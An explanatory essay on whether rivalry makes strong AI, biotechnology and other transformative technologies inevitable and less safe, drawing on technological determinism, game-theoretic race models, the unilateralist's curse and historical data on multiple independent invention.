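# Does competition make transformative technologies inevitable, and does it make them less safe?

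## What "inevitable" means and how a race works

Strong artificial intelligence, biotechnology and tools for adapting to climate change could each alter how billions of people live. Many people believe that such technologies will arrive whatever any one person, company or country decides, because rivals will build what others decline to build. Many also believe that this rivalry makes the technologies more dangerous, since a developer who stops to test may fall behind one who doesn't. Whether the technologies are inevitable and whether rivalry makes their use safer or more dangerous are separate questions. A technology that is certain to arrive could still be developed carefully, and developers could race recklessly even though they could have avoided racing.

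People usually use "strong AI" to mean something close to artificial general intelligence, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines as systems that are at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. Some strategists expect that whoever controls such systems first could dominate everyone else, which would make being first worth almost any sacrifice.

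Biotechnology alters living things for human purposes, from microbes that make insulin to crops with edited genes. A patent can make the first firm to market rich, and some of the same laboratory methods could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Climate adaptation is a looser category that includes sea walls, drought-tolerant seed, cooling and flood forecasting. Seed companies compete much as drug companies do, but a town gains little by finishing its sea wall before the next town does, so "race" may not be the right word there.

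Talk of an "AI race" also tends to mix competition between companies with rivalry between states. Customers, courts and regulators can punish a company that cuts corners, but no one has that power over the United States and China. A company that comes second in a market loses profits, while a state may fear that coming second in a military technology will end its independence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off at both levels. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious firm, and a government may forgo safety measures that it expects other governments to skip.

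### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean that people will discover it eventually, that it will come soon, that it will take roughly the form people now expect, or that people will use it widely despite knowing the harm it does. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

Technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter, underlies all of them. (The term can also mean that technology determines the shape of society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist.) The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) made a careful case for a fixed course in *Do Machines Make History?*. He argued that societies which want productive technology must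 take its stages in order, so they could not have the steam-mill before the hand-mill or nuclear power before electricity. He pointed out that separate inventors often reach the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps, and that scientists can often predict the general abilities of technology decades ahead. He attributed the fixed order to limits on what people know and what they can manufacture at a given time. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, understood steam well enough but were held back by the difficulty of making a piston that fit its cylinder.

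Heilbroner called this a plausible hypothesis and did not claim to have proved it. Even if he was right, the argument supports only eventual discovery. He said that it gives no timetable, and his own example shows how long the wait can be. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device many centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam. Someone who accepts the whole argument still cannot tell whether a given machine is five years away or two hundred, and that difference matters to anyone who wants time to make the technology safe.

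Whether a technology arrives in the expected form is another separate question. Heilbroner quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who found 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that invention is not random, which seems fair. But if there are 21 ways to fly, someone certain that people would fly could still know little about which machine they would use, and some machines are much safer than others. Similarly, even if some version of strong AI was bound to come, a system that only answers questions would pose different dangers from one that acts unsupervised for weeks.

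Even if a technology's discovery is inevitable, its wide use may not be. French manufacturers introduced the system of interchangeable parts, and the English later came to it independently, a repeated discovery of the kind determinists cite. Yet Heilbroner recounts that neither country adopted the system widely, because governments took no interest and there was no market pressure to use it. It succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Interchangeable parts did no great harm, whereas a technology with known victims gives people one more reason to refuse it. Whether they act on that reason depends on who gains and who has the power to say no.

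The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction for AI. As a review in Jotwell describes their three stages, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on the model is an innovation, and the tool's spread through law firms is diffusion. Different people decide at each stage, so a law firm can turn down the tool even though no lawyer could have stopped a laboratory from inventing the model.

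Heilbroner himself ended some way short of fatalism. He thought technology looked like an impersonal force mainly in societies where markets drove both invention and its spread while the means of public control were still rudimentary. If so, inevitability is partly a fact about institutions, and the question becomes what competition does to the people inside them. (The argument that it leaves them no choice at all needs its own examination.)

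### Races, safety margins and who pays

A race is a contest to reach a technology before rivals, in which latecomers lose some or all of the reward for being first. In a winner-take-all race, the first to finish gets nearly all of the reward, but most races are less extreme. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race in which the winner "takes more". In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the winner's advantage ranges from nothing to everything.

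Researchers disagree about whether a race must have a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it must, and say there is no such thing as a GDP race. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race in which companies compete simply to stay ahead.

Not every new technology rewards the first developer. A first mover may win patents, scarce data and talent, and customers who find it costly to switch. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, watch which products sell and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that the latecomer's advantages often outweigh the leader's, and they present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Whether there is a race therefore has to be established for each technology.

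When there is a race, it affects the safety margin, meaning the testing, safeguards and spare time that help prevent a serious accident once a technology is in use. A developer with a six-month lead can spend five months on tests and still come first, but one with a week's lead can't unless its rivals also stop to test. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make this point in *The Manhattan Trap* about states racing to build superintelligent AI. A close race would remove the extra time for safety work that advocates of speed often say a lead would provide.

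Even without rivals, a developer may keep too small a safety margin, because part of the damage falls on others. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the one who causes it an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failed brake endangers Volkswagen's customers, but also pedestrians, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Unless a court or regulator makes the manufacturer pay for harm to pedestrians, it has too little reason to protect them.

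Rivalry can then set off a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its standards because the others do or may. One company trims its testing and improves its expected place in the race. The others, now further behind, trim theirs to catch up. They may end up in much the same order as before, with the same chances of winning, but each with a more dangerous product. A price war has the same structure but benefits the public, whereas in a contest over safety outsiders bear part of the risk.

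Competition can also improve safety. In a race to the top, rivals raise their standards because customers, staff or regulators reward them for it. Customers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, a bad accident damages a firm's reputation, and employees may object to work they consider harmful. These incentives depend on people being able to tell how safe a product is. Air passengers cannot inspect flight software, and buyers of complex AI systems are in a similar position, so a careful developer may go unrewarded. Customers also pay mainly for their own protection, so a race to the top would probably protect drivers better than pedestrians, unless the law also protects pedestrians.

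### Care or haste: two games

Two tables from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, make the problem more exact. Developers A and B each choose care or haste without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is hasty |
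|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Rushing gives A one more point in either case, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both being careful. Trust does not help, because A would still do better by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

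In the other game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is hasty | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only two outcomes have changed. Mutual care has risen from 3 to 4, and haste against a careful rival has fallen from 4 to 3. Now A's best choice is to match B. Mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone, so two developers who suspect each other can get stuck in mutual haste.

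Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A's average payoff is then 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from haste, so care is better when *p* is above one half. The trust required falls as mutual care becomes more valuable. If mutual care is worth 10 instead of 4, A should be careful whenever *p* is above one eighth. This is why inspections can work in a stag hunt even when they are far from perfect. They only have to reassure two parties who would both rather be careful, without punishing anyone.

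To escape a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. If a regulator fines a hasty player 2 points, A gets only 2 for haste against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one, so care becomes the better choice whatever B does. Companies can be subject to such a regulator, but states would have to create the equivalent themselves, through treaties or threats. Enforcement also requires a clear standard of care, which may be hard to set because care comes in degrees and a company can fall short of it without meaning to.

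The other way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to play it repeatedly. Suppose that after each round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so that play lasts four rounds on average. If two developers each stay careful until the other rushes, and always rush after that, each can expect 12 points. A developer who always rushes against such a partner can expect 10, from 4 points in the first round and 2 in each of three further rounds. If both always rush, each can expect 8, and a developer who starts out careful against one who always rushes can expect 7. These totals are in the same order as the payoffs of a stag hunt, so a developer who trusts the other to be careful now does best by being careful too. This works only if another round is likely enough, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could leave developers with something more like a single round.

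Researchers disagree about which table fits strong AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 3. They cut the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination, and the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers, a state still does as well by racing as by restraint if its rival holds back, and better, 1 versus 0, if its rival races. Their argument therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation to break the tie in favor of restraint.

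Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the contest between states is a stag hunt, since each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. They also show how a state with that preference might build it anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers both outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about survival, it will build. If inspections or a treaty reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer.

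## The argument that competition leaves no choice

The fear that a rival will build superintelligence is one case of a general argument that many engineers and executives apply to any powerful technology and anyone who might build it. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. As long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide.
2. Some technologies give their adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and nothing else does the same job nearly as well.
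3. When one group adopts such a technology, the others must follow or lose wealth and power to it.
4. Nobody is able to make all the rivals hold back at once.
5. Therefore, if one builder refuses, another will do the work, and the refusal achieves a delay at most.

### From possible to compulsory

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called his version of the starting point the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He compared research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where people pour decides which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. In his view, even neglected technologies get developed eventually, because progress elsewhere brings better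 instruments and understanding, until a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom saw two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop it and never do so, even though research continued. Anyone who wants to ban a technology permanently is hoping for the second outcome, so the conjecture is not evidence against them without some further reason to think that bans fail. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a capability will be obtained, and Bostrom added that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

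Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a reason to think that refusals fail. He published his theory in 2015 and restated it in February 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. He argued that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door, in reply to an older saying among historians that technology merely opens one. A small group can build whatever it likes, he says, but it needs resources to spread its way of living, so it has to compete economically. Over decades or centuries it will probably also face a military threat. Societies that use a new technology to their advantage gain at the expense of the others, which then copy them or shrink.

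His main case is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853. A less dramatic case comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its ideas of local democracy, and moved to a national grid only when the pressure of war made the extra cost excessive. In both cases people made a real choice and kept to it for a long time, so this determinism is weaker than the word suggests.

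Many historians of technology reject such theories because they find only people making decisions in the records, never an impersonal force. Dafoe compares these historians to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves. The scientists dismiss a colleague who correctly observes that the water rises when the moon is overhead but can't explain why.

A harder problem, which Dafoe acknowledges, is that wars are rare, so most of the pressure has to work through people's expectations. He suggests that people rehearse threats in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. But he grants that an observer could equally attribute their behavior to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain hardly chooses its housing policy for fear of a French invasion, Dafoe conceded that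 military pressure is weaker than it was, but said that the fear of losing ground to an adversary can still drive reform at home. It is therefore hard to tell whether rivals would punish a refusal or people only believe they would.

### The case of AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the argument for AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and according to Fortune all three previously worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI's progress and its economic effects. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They cite inventions that several people made independently and similar tools in civilizations that never met, and they conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same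 order whatever anyone chooses.

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They accept cloning as an exception so far, but say it would take many decades to yield a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

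They think AI resembles the weapons more than the power stations, since a machine could in principle do any job. They also don't expect businesses to settle for AI that only assists workers. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion from a different position. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and worries a good deal about the dangers. He nevertheless calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is so simple, he says, that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies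 stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no means of enforcement that could persuade them otherwise. (He has since called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities.)

Amodei's argument depends on enforcement much more than the Mechanize essay's does. Someone could accept everything he says about how simple the recipe is and still want to slow down if they could check that others were slowing too.

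### Replaceability in numbers

How much a refusal achieves depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if a given person, company or country declined. Suppose *n* builders could each develop a technology, and each independently goes ahead with probability *p*. The chance that all hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.3, the results are as follows:

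| Number of builders | Chance that someone goes ahead | Chance that someone still does if one builder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If each of ten builders independently has a 30 percent chance of going ahead, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will, and one builder's refusal lowers that by only about a percentage point. With two builders, one refusal lowers the chance by 21 points, or by 70 if the builder who refuses would otherwise certainly have gone ahead. Whether "someone else will do it" is a good excuse therefore depends heavily on how many others really could, and people who use the excuse seldom count them.

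The table's figures also hold only if the builders decide independently. Suppose all ten need chips from one supplier, which has an even chance of refusing to sell to any of them. Nobody can build if it refuses, and each builder independently goes ahead with probability 0.6 if it sells. Each builder's overall chance is still 0.3, but the chance that someone builds drops from 97 per cent to about 50. If a single court ruling decided whether all ten built, and had a 30 per cent chance of permitting the work, the chance that someone builds would be 30 per cent however many builders there were.

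Amodei's own proposal assumes that how fast rivals build AI depends partly on policy. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks would hold those states back for a few years. The democracies could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully, while a common legal framework governed the race among their own companies. He expects only a "slight moderation" from this.

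A determinist can answer that suppliers don't remain indispensable. A country that can't buy chips has a reason to learn to make them. Barnett and colleagues note that smugglers got around Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery. Any barrier is also less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If a ban has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years but only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty.

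Yet imperfect restrictions can still delay a technology for a long time. Suppose each of the ten builders decides anew every year, with a 30 per cent chance of building. The average wait until someone builds is then about one year. If inspections and penalties reduce each builder's yearly chance to 1 per cent, someone will still build eventually, but the average wait is more than ten years.

### When the most optimistic builder decides

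Having many possible builders causes problems even when none of them wants to beat the others. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who care only about the common good, each of whom could start a project that would affect everyone. They show that if each agent acts on personal judgment alone, the project will go ahead more often than it should, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

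Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and each of ten laboratories has an independent 30 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the opposite. If any one of them can act alone, there is a 97 per cent chance that somebody runs the experiment. If they vote and proceed only when at least six are in favor, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Each laboratory is as likely to be mistaken as before, but the most optimistic one can no longer decide for all of them.

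*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same problem at auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower. A laboratory could similarly ask why nobody else has run an experiment that several others could have run. This is harder to do in a race, because the others may be working in secret or may be slower.

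Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position defer to some extent to the judgment of the group. But groups also oppose good ideas, and according to a reply titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. Still, given the arithmetic, a harmful project can be almost certain to happen just because ten people had the chance to misjudge it, so it is hard to treat inevitability as evidence that a project is good.

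### What a refusal can still change

Even if someone is certain to build a technology, one person or company may affect when it arrives, what form it takes and who leads. Barnett and colleagues concede the point about timing, since they describe the only real choice as whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. If their company can bring full automation forward, people who decline to join the company can presumably delay automation a little.

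How much a researcher's refusal matters depends on how scarce such researchers are. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply to Mechanize, that few researchers can push AI forward and that money alone can't replace them. He cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to a single researcher, who turned it down until the company reportedly added another $500 million. This scarcity may not last, in which case a refusal would matter less each year. Three months after Drago's reply, Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors without help.

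Critics of determinism often say that "eventually" does not mean "soon". Dafoe replies that a breakthrough happens within a window of time. The main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to use them, and once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can find by chance what the experts missed. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

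Drago reads the same history differently. Google published the research behind modern language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI forward by decades. Nobody can directly test that claim, and a two-year gap in one case is weak evidence of how long the window usually is. But if powerful AI could be as near as Amodei believes, two extra years would be a large share of the time left for safety work.

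Determinists also make a moral argument that delay leads to deaths. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that would greatly extend the lives of billions of people. They need this argument as well as inevitability, because the fact that something will happen is no reason to hurry it. Drago points out that earlier in 2025 Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. The founders reply that taxes and welfare would spread the wealth. If that is uncertain, some people might prefer to settle how the wealth will be shared before wages fall.

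Refusal can also change who leads, sometimes for the worse. If only careful people refuse, careless ones will do the work. Although Dafoe is interested in impersonal forces, he went to work at DeepMind partly because he thinks a lot depends on the character of the people involved at pivotal moments. But most people who join a race probably consider themselves more careful than whoever would have taken their place. A new company also adds a competitor, which may shrink the lead that another developer would have used for testing.

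The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technologies with similar uses can favor different kinds of politics. In Dafoe's summary of his argument, nuclear power needs central control and a strong security apparatus, while local communities can manage wind and solar power. AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them may differ in the same way. Drago favors assistants that answer only to their users, cheap models that small firms can run themselves, and narrow systems that are superhuman at one scientific task.

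Dafoe is sympathetic to this sort of steering and gives the seat belt as an example, since somebody could have invented it before the car. But he doubts that people can often do it, because they have to find two workable technical paths and then foresee the consequences of each. Finding the paths is hard enough that anyone who could do it reliably could build a successful business on that skill.

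### How far law and money shape the demand

The Mechanize essay treats economic incentives as unavoidable, much like physical limits. But what a business wants to buy depends partly on the law. Suppose that each year an automated system saves a firm $50,000 compared with an employee who has good software, but does $80,000 of damage to outsiders. If the outsiders bear the damage, the firm will buy the system. If the courts make the firm pay for it, the firm will keep the employee or look for a less harmful system.

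In this example, lenient courts leave a country $30,000 a year worse off for each system if the victims live there. A determinist would say that a country with strict courts will lose out to a lenient one, as Barnett and colleagues say of any nation that declines to adopt AI. But the lenient country gains an edge only if the victims are foreigners, or if the damage comes so late that the advantage has already been decisive. Firms will still buy a system under strict liability if its benefits exceed the damage, so liability is better at changing the form of a technology than at preventing it.

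Governments can also create substitutes that make restraint practical. Barnett and colleagues offer energy as a case where restraint was easy, but Drago uses the same example to argue against them. For a long time, he says, fossil fuels had no good substitute either. Governments and investors then put money into renewable energy before it could compete, and its costs fell as the industry grew. He hopes AI that assists workers could develop the same way, since it has more potential customers and its makers can learn from them faster. He warns that this has to happen while ordinary people still earn enough to be worth selling to.

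Dafoe suspects that claims of this kind are often overstated, and that early investment in a different path would usually have led back to the one people took. Drago's case for assistants also relied on the poor quality of autonomous AI agents in 2025, which was unlikely to last. The energy example shows that a substitute can be made, but not that an assistant could match a machine that works without anyone present. The example of the thousand cleaning robots still gives some reason to doubt that it could.

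Drago's more basic complaint is that the Mechanize position can't be tested. Its defenders say a technology offered no decisive advantage both when people hold it back and when a government forces it into existence early, as the United States did with the moon landings. The complaint is partly fair, because the claim began as one about technology in general and narrowed to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no substitute. But the founders exempt cloning on the grounds that any competitive advantage from it would take many decades to arrive, and that reason doesn't depend on cloning having been held back. A fair test would need a list of decisive technologies drawn up before anyone knew which ones people had managed to hold back.

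### Believing it and making it true

Drago also suspects that the argument helps bring about what it predicts. Karl Marx held that revolution was a law of history, but he also wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. Mechanize similarly declares full automation inevitable and ends its essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Good engineers who believe the work will happen without them have less reason to turn it down, and if they join, it becomes more likely to happen.

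Predictions can also be self-fulfilling between rivals. In the stag hunt described earlier, being careful is the better choice as long as a developer thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If a developer puts the chance at 60 per cent, then reads a persuasive argument that nobody will ever slow down and lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, rushing becomes the better choice, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and self-fulfilling, but he doesn't consider whether his own statement that slowing down is untenable might also be self-fulfilling.

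Determinists can reply that a belief may be both self-fulfilling and true. In a prisoner's dilemma, more optimism about the rival would change nothing. Dafoe adds that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of where they will meet resistance, or they will waste their effort where others fully counteract it. This is good advice, but following it requires knowing which game the rivals are playing, and researchers still disagree about that in the case of strong AI.

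In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objects to the assumption that humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. He thinks the long-term trend is toward more coordination, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Dafoe's theory allows for this. He accepts that military competition has declined a lot and that the world shares much more of a common culture than it did a century ago. Either change could weaken the pressure to adopt whatever a rival adopts. The determinists' best answer is that coordination may come too slowly. International institutions with real powers of inspection usually take many years to build, and Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away.

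## Whether inventions would have come anyway

The argument that competition leaves no choice assumes that if one person doesn't invent something, someone else will. History offers a partial test, because if people often invented the same thing independently, losing any one of them would have changed little. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, only hours ahead of Elisha Gray, and the Mechanize essay relies on such coincidences.

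### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list, drawn from histories of science and engineering, included calculus, the telegraph and the theory of natural selection. At least six men claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors (quoted in Kelly 2010).

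Their standard for "the same" discovery was fairly loose. They left out the circulation of the blood because its two claimants had contributed such different things, but kept the nebular hypothesis about the origin of the solar system, even though Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. They also paired findings that were far apart in time, such as the results on heredity that Gregor Mendel reported in 1865 and three other botanists reached in 1900. Genetics evidently didn't depend on Mendel, but biologists went without it for 35 years.

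Ogburn saw little point in listing inventions that only one person had made. Once an invention is widely known, he argued, nobody has any reason to invent it again, so having only one inventor doesn't prove that nobody else would have invented it. That is true, but without a list of those inventions, nobody can work out what share of all inventions were made more than once.

By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by people who could not have copied him. The general claim is harder to test, because Merton could always say that a lone discoverer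 had got there before the others finished.

Merton was more cautious in a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so they can't tell how many competent scientists it takes to make a solution likely within, say, ten years. If a funding agency gives only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked certain may not come for a long time. Merton also thought that genius mattered, because although others would eventually rediscover a great scientist's work, it would take a considerable number of them to do it.

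In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) examined the most famous inventors, choosing his cases from the stories American children learn at school. He counted an invention as pioneering if it created a new market, opened up opportunities in existing ones or made a current technology obsolete. For the large majority of these inventions, he found that several people had developed the same thing at about the same time. A history of the steamboat, for example, credits eight inventors, including Robert Fulton, with early versions. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention independently. But people sue over patents that are worth money, so this figure may not apply to other patents.

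IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) disputes Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) raises an objection that matters more for inevitability, which is that the supposedly simultaneous inventors did not have the same invention. For example, Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Two dozen people invented a glowing filament in a bulb, but far fewer invented a lamp that lasted long enough to sell. An invention therefore looks more inevitable when it is described more abstractly. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley answered his critics that inventors both build on and race against each other, which could be true whether inventions are described abstractly or specifically.

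### How often a second inventor turns up

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Brian Potter, 2025) tried to supply the missing single cases. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He counted anyone who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt along workable lines, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to leave out copying. Thomas Hancock, for instance, seems to have started work on vulcanized rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

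Potter found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of the 190 inventions, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Potter says many of the classifications were judgment calls. The count of 105 is generous, since it includes a patent that Julius Lilienfeld filed in 1926 for a kind of transistor, when nobody had the materials to make one work.

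In ordinary research, duplication is much rarer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects the estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models confidentially before they publish, and two economists used these deposits to find that separate teams were working on the same protein for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved about 0.02 per cent of patents.

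Clancy then asks what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that it will still be unpublished after 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Important ideas probably have the higher rate, because more people look for them. For example, papers on proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins that only one team had worked out. Clancy concludes that the main developments in science and technology would probably have happened anyway, but the specific forms they took would not.

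He thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance people recognize only afterward. Companies and governments already recognize the importance of the technologies they are racing to build, so Potter's rates are probably a better guide to those technologies than the rates for ordinary papers. A safeguard that few people are looking for is more like an ordinary paper, and it could easily arrive decades late if the one team working on it gives up.

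### What chance alone would produce

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that a long list of simultaneous inventions can come about without any of them being inevitable. Suppose that over some period each possible invention receives μ independent successes on average, and that they arrive at random. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* successes is μ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−μ</sup>/*k*!. With μ at 1, the results are as follows:

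| Independent successes | Share of possible inventions |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

In the model, about a quarter of possible inventions have two or more inventors, which is enough to fill a long list, and more than a third are never made. Historians see only the inventions that were made. Of these, 42 per cent have more than one inventor, so historians could easily conclude that inventions are bound to happen. The model also implies that inventions with two inventors are three times as common as those with three, and pairs do predominate in the lists. If inventions were nearly certain to come once conditions were right, those with many inventors would be common and those with only one would be rare.

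Working backward from Potter's figures, the same formula gives an estimate of how many possible inventions were missed. If 72 of 190 known inventions had more than one successful inventor, μ is about 0.9, and about 41 per cent of possible inventions were missed. With his looser count of 105, μ is about 1.4 and 24 per cent were missed. For only 3 per cent to be missed, about 90 per cent of known inventions would need to have had more than one inventor.

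These figures are rough, and there is good reason to think they overstate how many inventions are never made. The model assumes that one success doesn't discourage other attempts, but people usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it. Some inventions with a single inventor would therefore have had a second if the first had failed. But the model also assumes the same average number of inventors for every invention, when the number actually ranges from many to none, so more of the obscure inventions will be missing than it implies.

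Simonton's model is compatible with eventual discovery, because "never made" means only "not made during the period". If successes keep arriving at an average of one per period, the share of inventions not yet made falls from 37 per cent after one period to 5 per cent after three. The model counts more against the idea that an invention will come soon after it becomes possible.

### People who were out of touch

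Civilizations that had no contact provide another test. People in the Americas and in Eurasia separately domesticated crops, built cities, smelted copper, and devised writing and calendars. Determinists are right to find these parallels impressive, but the list of inventions was chosen after the results were known. Categories as broad as "cities" and "calendars" can also make very different things look alike. Some of the similarities are more specific, though. Maya glyphs and Mesopotamian cuneiform both combine signs for whole words with signs for syllables.

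Isolated civilizations also differed in what they invented. Mesoamerican potters made small figures with working wheels, but archaeologists have found no carts there from before the Spanish arrived. Metalworkers in the Americas never smelted iron before Europeans came, although people in Eurasia had done so for more than two thousand years. A determinist can reply that a cart is not much use without an ox to pull it. This is reasonable, but it makes the invention depend on local circumstances, and there have been too few isolated civilizations to say how often such circumstances matter.

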